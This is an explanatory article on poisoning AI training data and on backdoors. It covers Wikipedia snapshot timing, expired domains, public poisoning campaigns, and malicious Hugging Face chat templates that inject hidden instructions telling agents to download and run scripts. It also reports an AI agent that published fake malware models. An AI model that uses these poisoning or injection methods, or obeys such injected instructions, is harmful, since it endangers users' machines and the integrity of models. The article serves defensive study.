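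Wikipedia has a different weakness. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a malicious edit that is present when a snapshot is taken stays in that snapshot even if volunteers revert it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who timed edits to the predictable snapshot schedule could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, though the poisoned share of the text could be much smaller. The estimate assumes that the attacker tries to edit every article, which they say bans and limits on editing would probably prevent. These obstacles matter less if a few hundred documents are enough, as they were for the gibberish backdoor. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

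Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had already carried out the expired-domain attack by looking for domains that had changed owner and now served different pictures. In one collection, the only real match was a domain reseller showing advertisements. They found no match in LAION-400M, although about 180 million pictures had changed in some way, and none of the few thousand domains they inspected looked malicious. However, more than four million domains had at least one changed picture, and the automatic comparison ignored very small changes, so they could have missed a careful attack on a few domains.

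### What dataset maintainers changed

The maintainers of six collections responded by publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. Carlini and colleagues added an option to the most popular download tool to discard any picture that no longer matches its hash.

The hash check stops the expired-domain attack but discards a lot of good data, because websites often resize or re-encode their pictures. Of 2.9 million pictures from one collection that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals. Users who need the data have a reason to leave the check off. Three large collections released after the first version of the paper included no hashes.

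Hashes also can't help if the page was already poisoned when the maintainer listed it. This case is more relevant to language models, since an attacker can publish text and wait for a crawler to collect it. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues recommended taking articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors correct it. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report a change to the snapshots. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is harder to protect because it has neither a trusted earlier version nor moderators who could spot a bad edit.

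### Warnings about coding agents

An attacker can also target the datasets and model checkpoints that developers download for post-training. *Trained to betray*, a post by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (November 2026), discusses how poisoned versions of these can lead to an attacker's code running on a victim's computer. Microsoft's summary of the post describes what such attacks can do but mentions no victims, so it is evidence only that they are feasible.

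A separate Microsoft project, Lazarus, was explicitly a demonstration. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that small changes to a model, made without retraining, caused an agent to carry out an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. Hu and colleagues had produced similar behaviour through pretraining data, also in their own models. An attacker can backdoor a checkpoint without poisoning any data, so finding a backdoored checkpoint in use would not by itself show that data poisoning had worked.

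### Public campaigns to poison training data

Some people are openly trying to poison AI training data. The best-known campaign, Poison Fountain, began in January 2026. The campaign asks website owners to add links that lead AI companies' crawlers to corrupted text, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. Futurism reports that a source told the news site The Register that the campaign's members work for major US AI companies.

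SC Media reports that the Poison Fountain campaign was inspired by research in which small amounts of poison were effective. But the campaign aims to make models worse in general, and in experiments by Halder and colleagues, such damage grew with the fraction of poisoned data. The campaign would probably need far more text than the 250 documents used to plant a backdoor with a rare trigger.

It is unknown how much of this text has reached a training set, or whether it has affected any model. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* notes that AI companies filter, clean and review data before training. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues showed that such filters can miss faulty code, but getting past a filter does not mean that the data will change what the finished model does.

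AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that r/poison, a looser group on the forum site Reddit, attracted 46,000 followers within months and once got the search engine DuckDuckGo to state falsely in an AI search summary that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

### Learned in training or found by search

The DuckDuckGo case probably had nothing to do with training. Many chatbots and search summaries look up web pages while composing an answer, so a false page can affect the answer without changing any weights. Underhill (2026), in *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers*, reports research on influencing AI answers through public web content. (GEO stands for generative engine optimisation, which means writing pages so that AI systems will use them.)

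Timing can sometimes show whether a chatbot learned a false claim in training or found it by searching. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page about a hot-dog-eating contest that never happened. The page ranked the journalist first among competitive eaters in technology journalism, and leading chatbots were repeating this less than 24 hours later. They almost certainly found the page by searching, since pretraining takes weeks or months, although Schneier presents the episode as poisoned training data.

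The influence of state propaganda on chatbots is harder to judge. A network of propaganda sites may publish the same false story for months, so a chatbot could get it from its training data or from a web search. Researchers disagree about which route explains why chatbots have repeated such stories. Answers from a chatbot that was able to search can't settle the question. A better test would turn search off and compare models trained before and after the stories appeared. Influence through training is at least possible, since *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* shifted the preferences of small models this way.

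None of this would be a backdoor, whichever route the story took. A backdoor makes a model depart from its normal behaviour on an input where the user has no reason to expect it. A propagandist wants the false claim to reach everyone who asks about the subject, and anyone who asks can see it. The subject is not a trigger just because the claim appears only when someone mentions it, since the true facts a model has learned also appear only when they are relevant.

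### Malicious models in a public repository

The closest anyone has come to finding a backdoor in circulation was on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models. Düzgün (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories there on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious models. Users had downloaded them 2,428 times, although one person may account for several downloads. Hugging Face then blocked all five (Dobler, *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware*, 2026).

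Some of these models had real triggers in their chat templates. A chat template is a small program that comes with the weights and arranges each conversation before the model reads it. When a user's message contained a certain phrase, the template added a hidden instruction for any agent with access to the computer to download and run a script. To the user, this would look just like a learned backdoor, but nobody had trained the model to respond to the phrase. Düzgün's tool can remove the malicious parts of the template while leaving the weights unchanged.

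The same tool looks for suspicious templates and hidden data without running the model. It can't detect learned behaviour, so the scan provides almost no evidence of how many of the 3.27 million repositories contain a learned backdoor.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes another case from that month, in which the security company JFrog found that an AI agent had published fake models on Hugging Face. Instead of weights, the first contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. The program ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's secrets. JFrog found no sign of a real victim, and Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day.

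### Why there might be no confirmed case

The lack of confirmed attacks is long-standing. In a talk with the same title as the paper *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini (2023) counted about 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning but almost no real attacks. The newer cases on Hugging Face are real attacks, but they use ordinary malicious software. The Gaperon models do have learned triggers, but their own developers planted them.

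To confirm an attack, someone would have to encounter the trigger, notice the odd behaviour and reproduce it. They would then have to rule out an ordinary error, a tampered template or a direct change to the weights, and trace the behaviour to documents in the training data. Outsiders can rarely trace it because companies seldom publish their training data. If the trigger is rare, people are also unlikely to encounter it.

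A simple calculation shows how much depends on these steps. Suppose $N$ deployed models have a backdoor from poisoned data, and each has an independent chance $c$ of becoming a publicly confirmed case. The probability of seeing no confirmed case at all is

$$(1-c)^N$$

If $c$ is 1%, then even with 50 such models there is a 61% chance that the public would know of none. If $c$ is 10%, that chance falls to 0.5%. Nobody knows $c$, but it must vary with the trigger. Users would soon report a model that produced gibberish after a common phrase. The absence of known cases is therefore decent evidence against backdoors of that kind, but very weak evidence against a backdoor whose trigger only the attacker would type.

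The lack of reported cases may also be partly due to timing. An attacker who acted on the 250-document result of October 2025 would have had to wait for a developer to collect the poisoned pages, train a model on them and release it. An attacker who succeeded might also leave the backdoor unused until it was worth exposing.

There is also good reason to think such attacks are rare, because attackers who want money or attention have easier options. The hot-dog page took 20 minutes to write and worked within a day, and a malicious template works as soon as someone runs the model. Poisoning pretraining data takes much longer, and the attacker can't check whether the developer collected the pages or the model learned from them.

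### How commercial training differs from the experiments

In the experiments, the researchers put every poisoned document into the training data themselves. A commercial developer collects only part of the web and discards much of what it collects. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents in the training data, a pipeline that discards nine out of ten of an attacker's pages means the attacker has to publish ten times as many, but it does not prevent the attack.

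How much poisoned data a pipeline discards probably depends on the type of poison. Deduplication would reduce many copies of one page to a single copy, but it should leave different pages that merely share a phrase. Quality filters should be better at catching gibberish than well-written text that teaches a model something harmful. The best evidence that a small, fixed number of poisoned documents is enough comes from the gibberish backdoor, which may therefore be one of the easier kinds to filter out.

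Commercial models also go through more training after the poisoned data. Large developers train on many more tasks than Hu and colleagues did in their short post-training, and often update a model several times after its release. This gives a backdoor more chances to fade. But reinforcement learning did little to remove backdoors whose triggers never appeared during it, and clean training sometimes suppressed backdoors without removing them, so the extra stages may help less than their length suggests.

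Attackers have one advantage outside the laboratory because a poisoned page can stay online for years and enter the training data of each new model, whereas an experiment ends after one training run. If one developer's filter removes the page, another's may still let it through, with no further work by the attacker.
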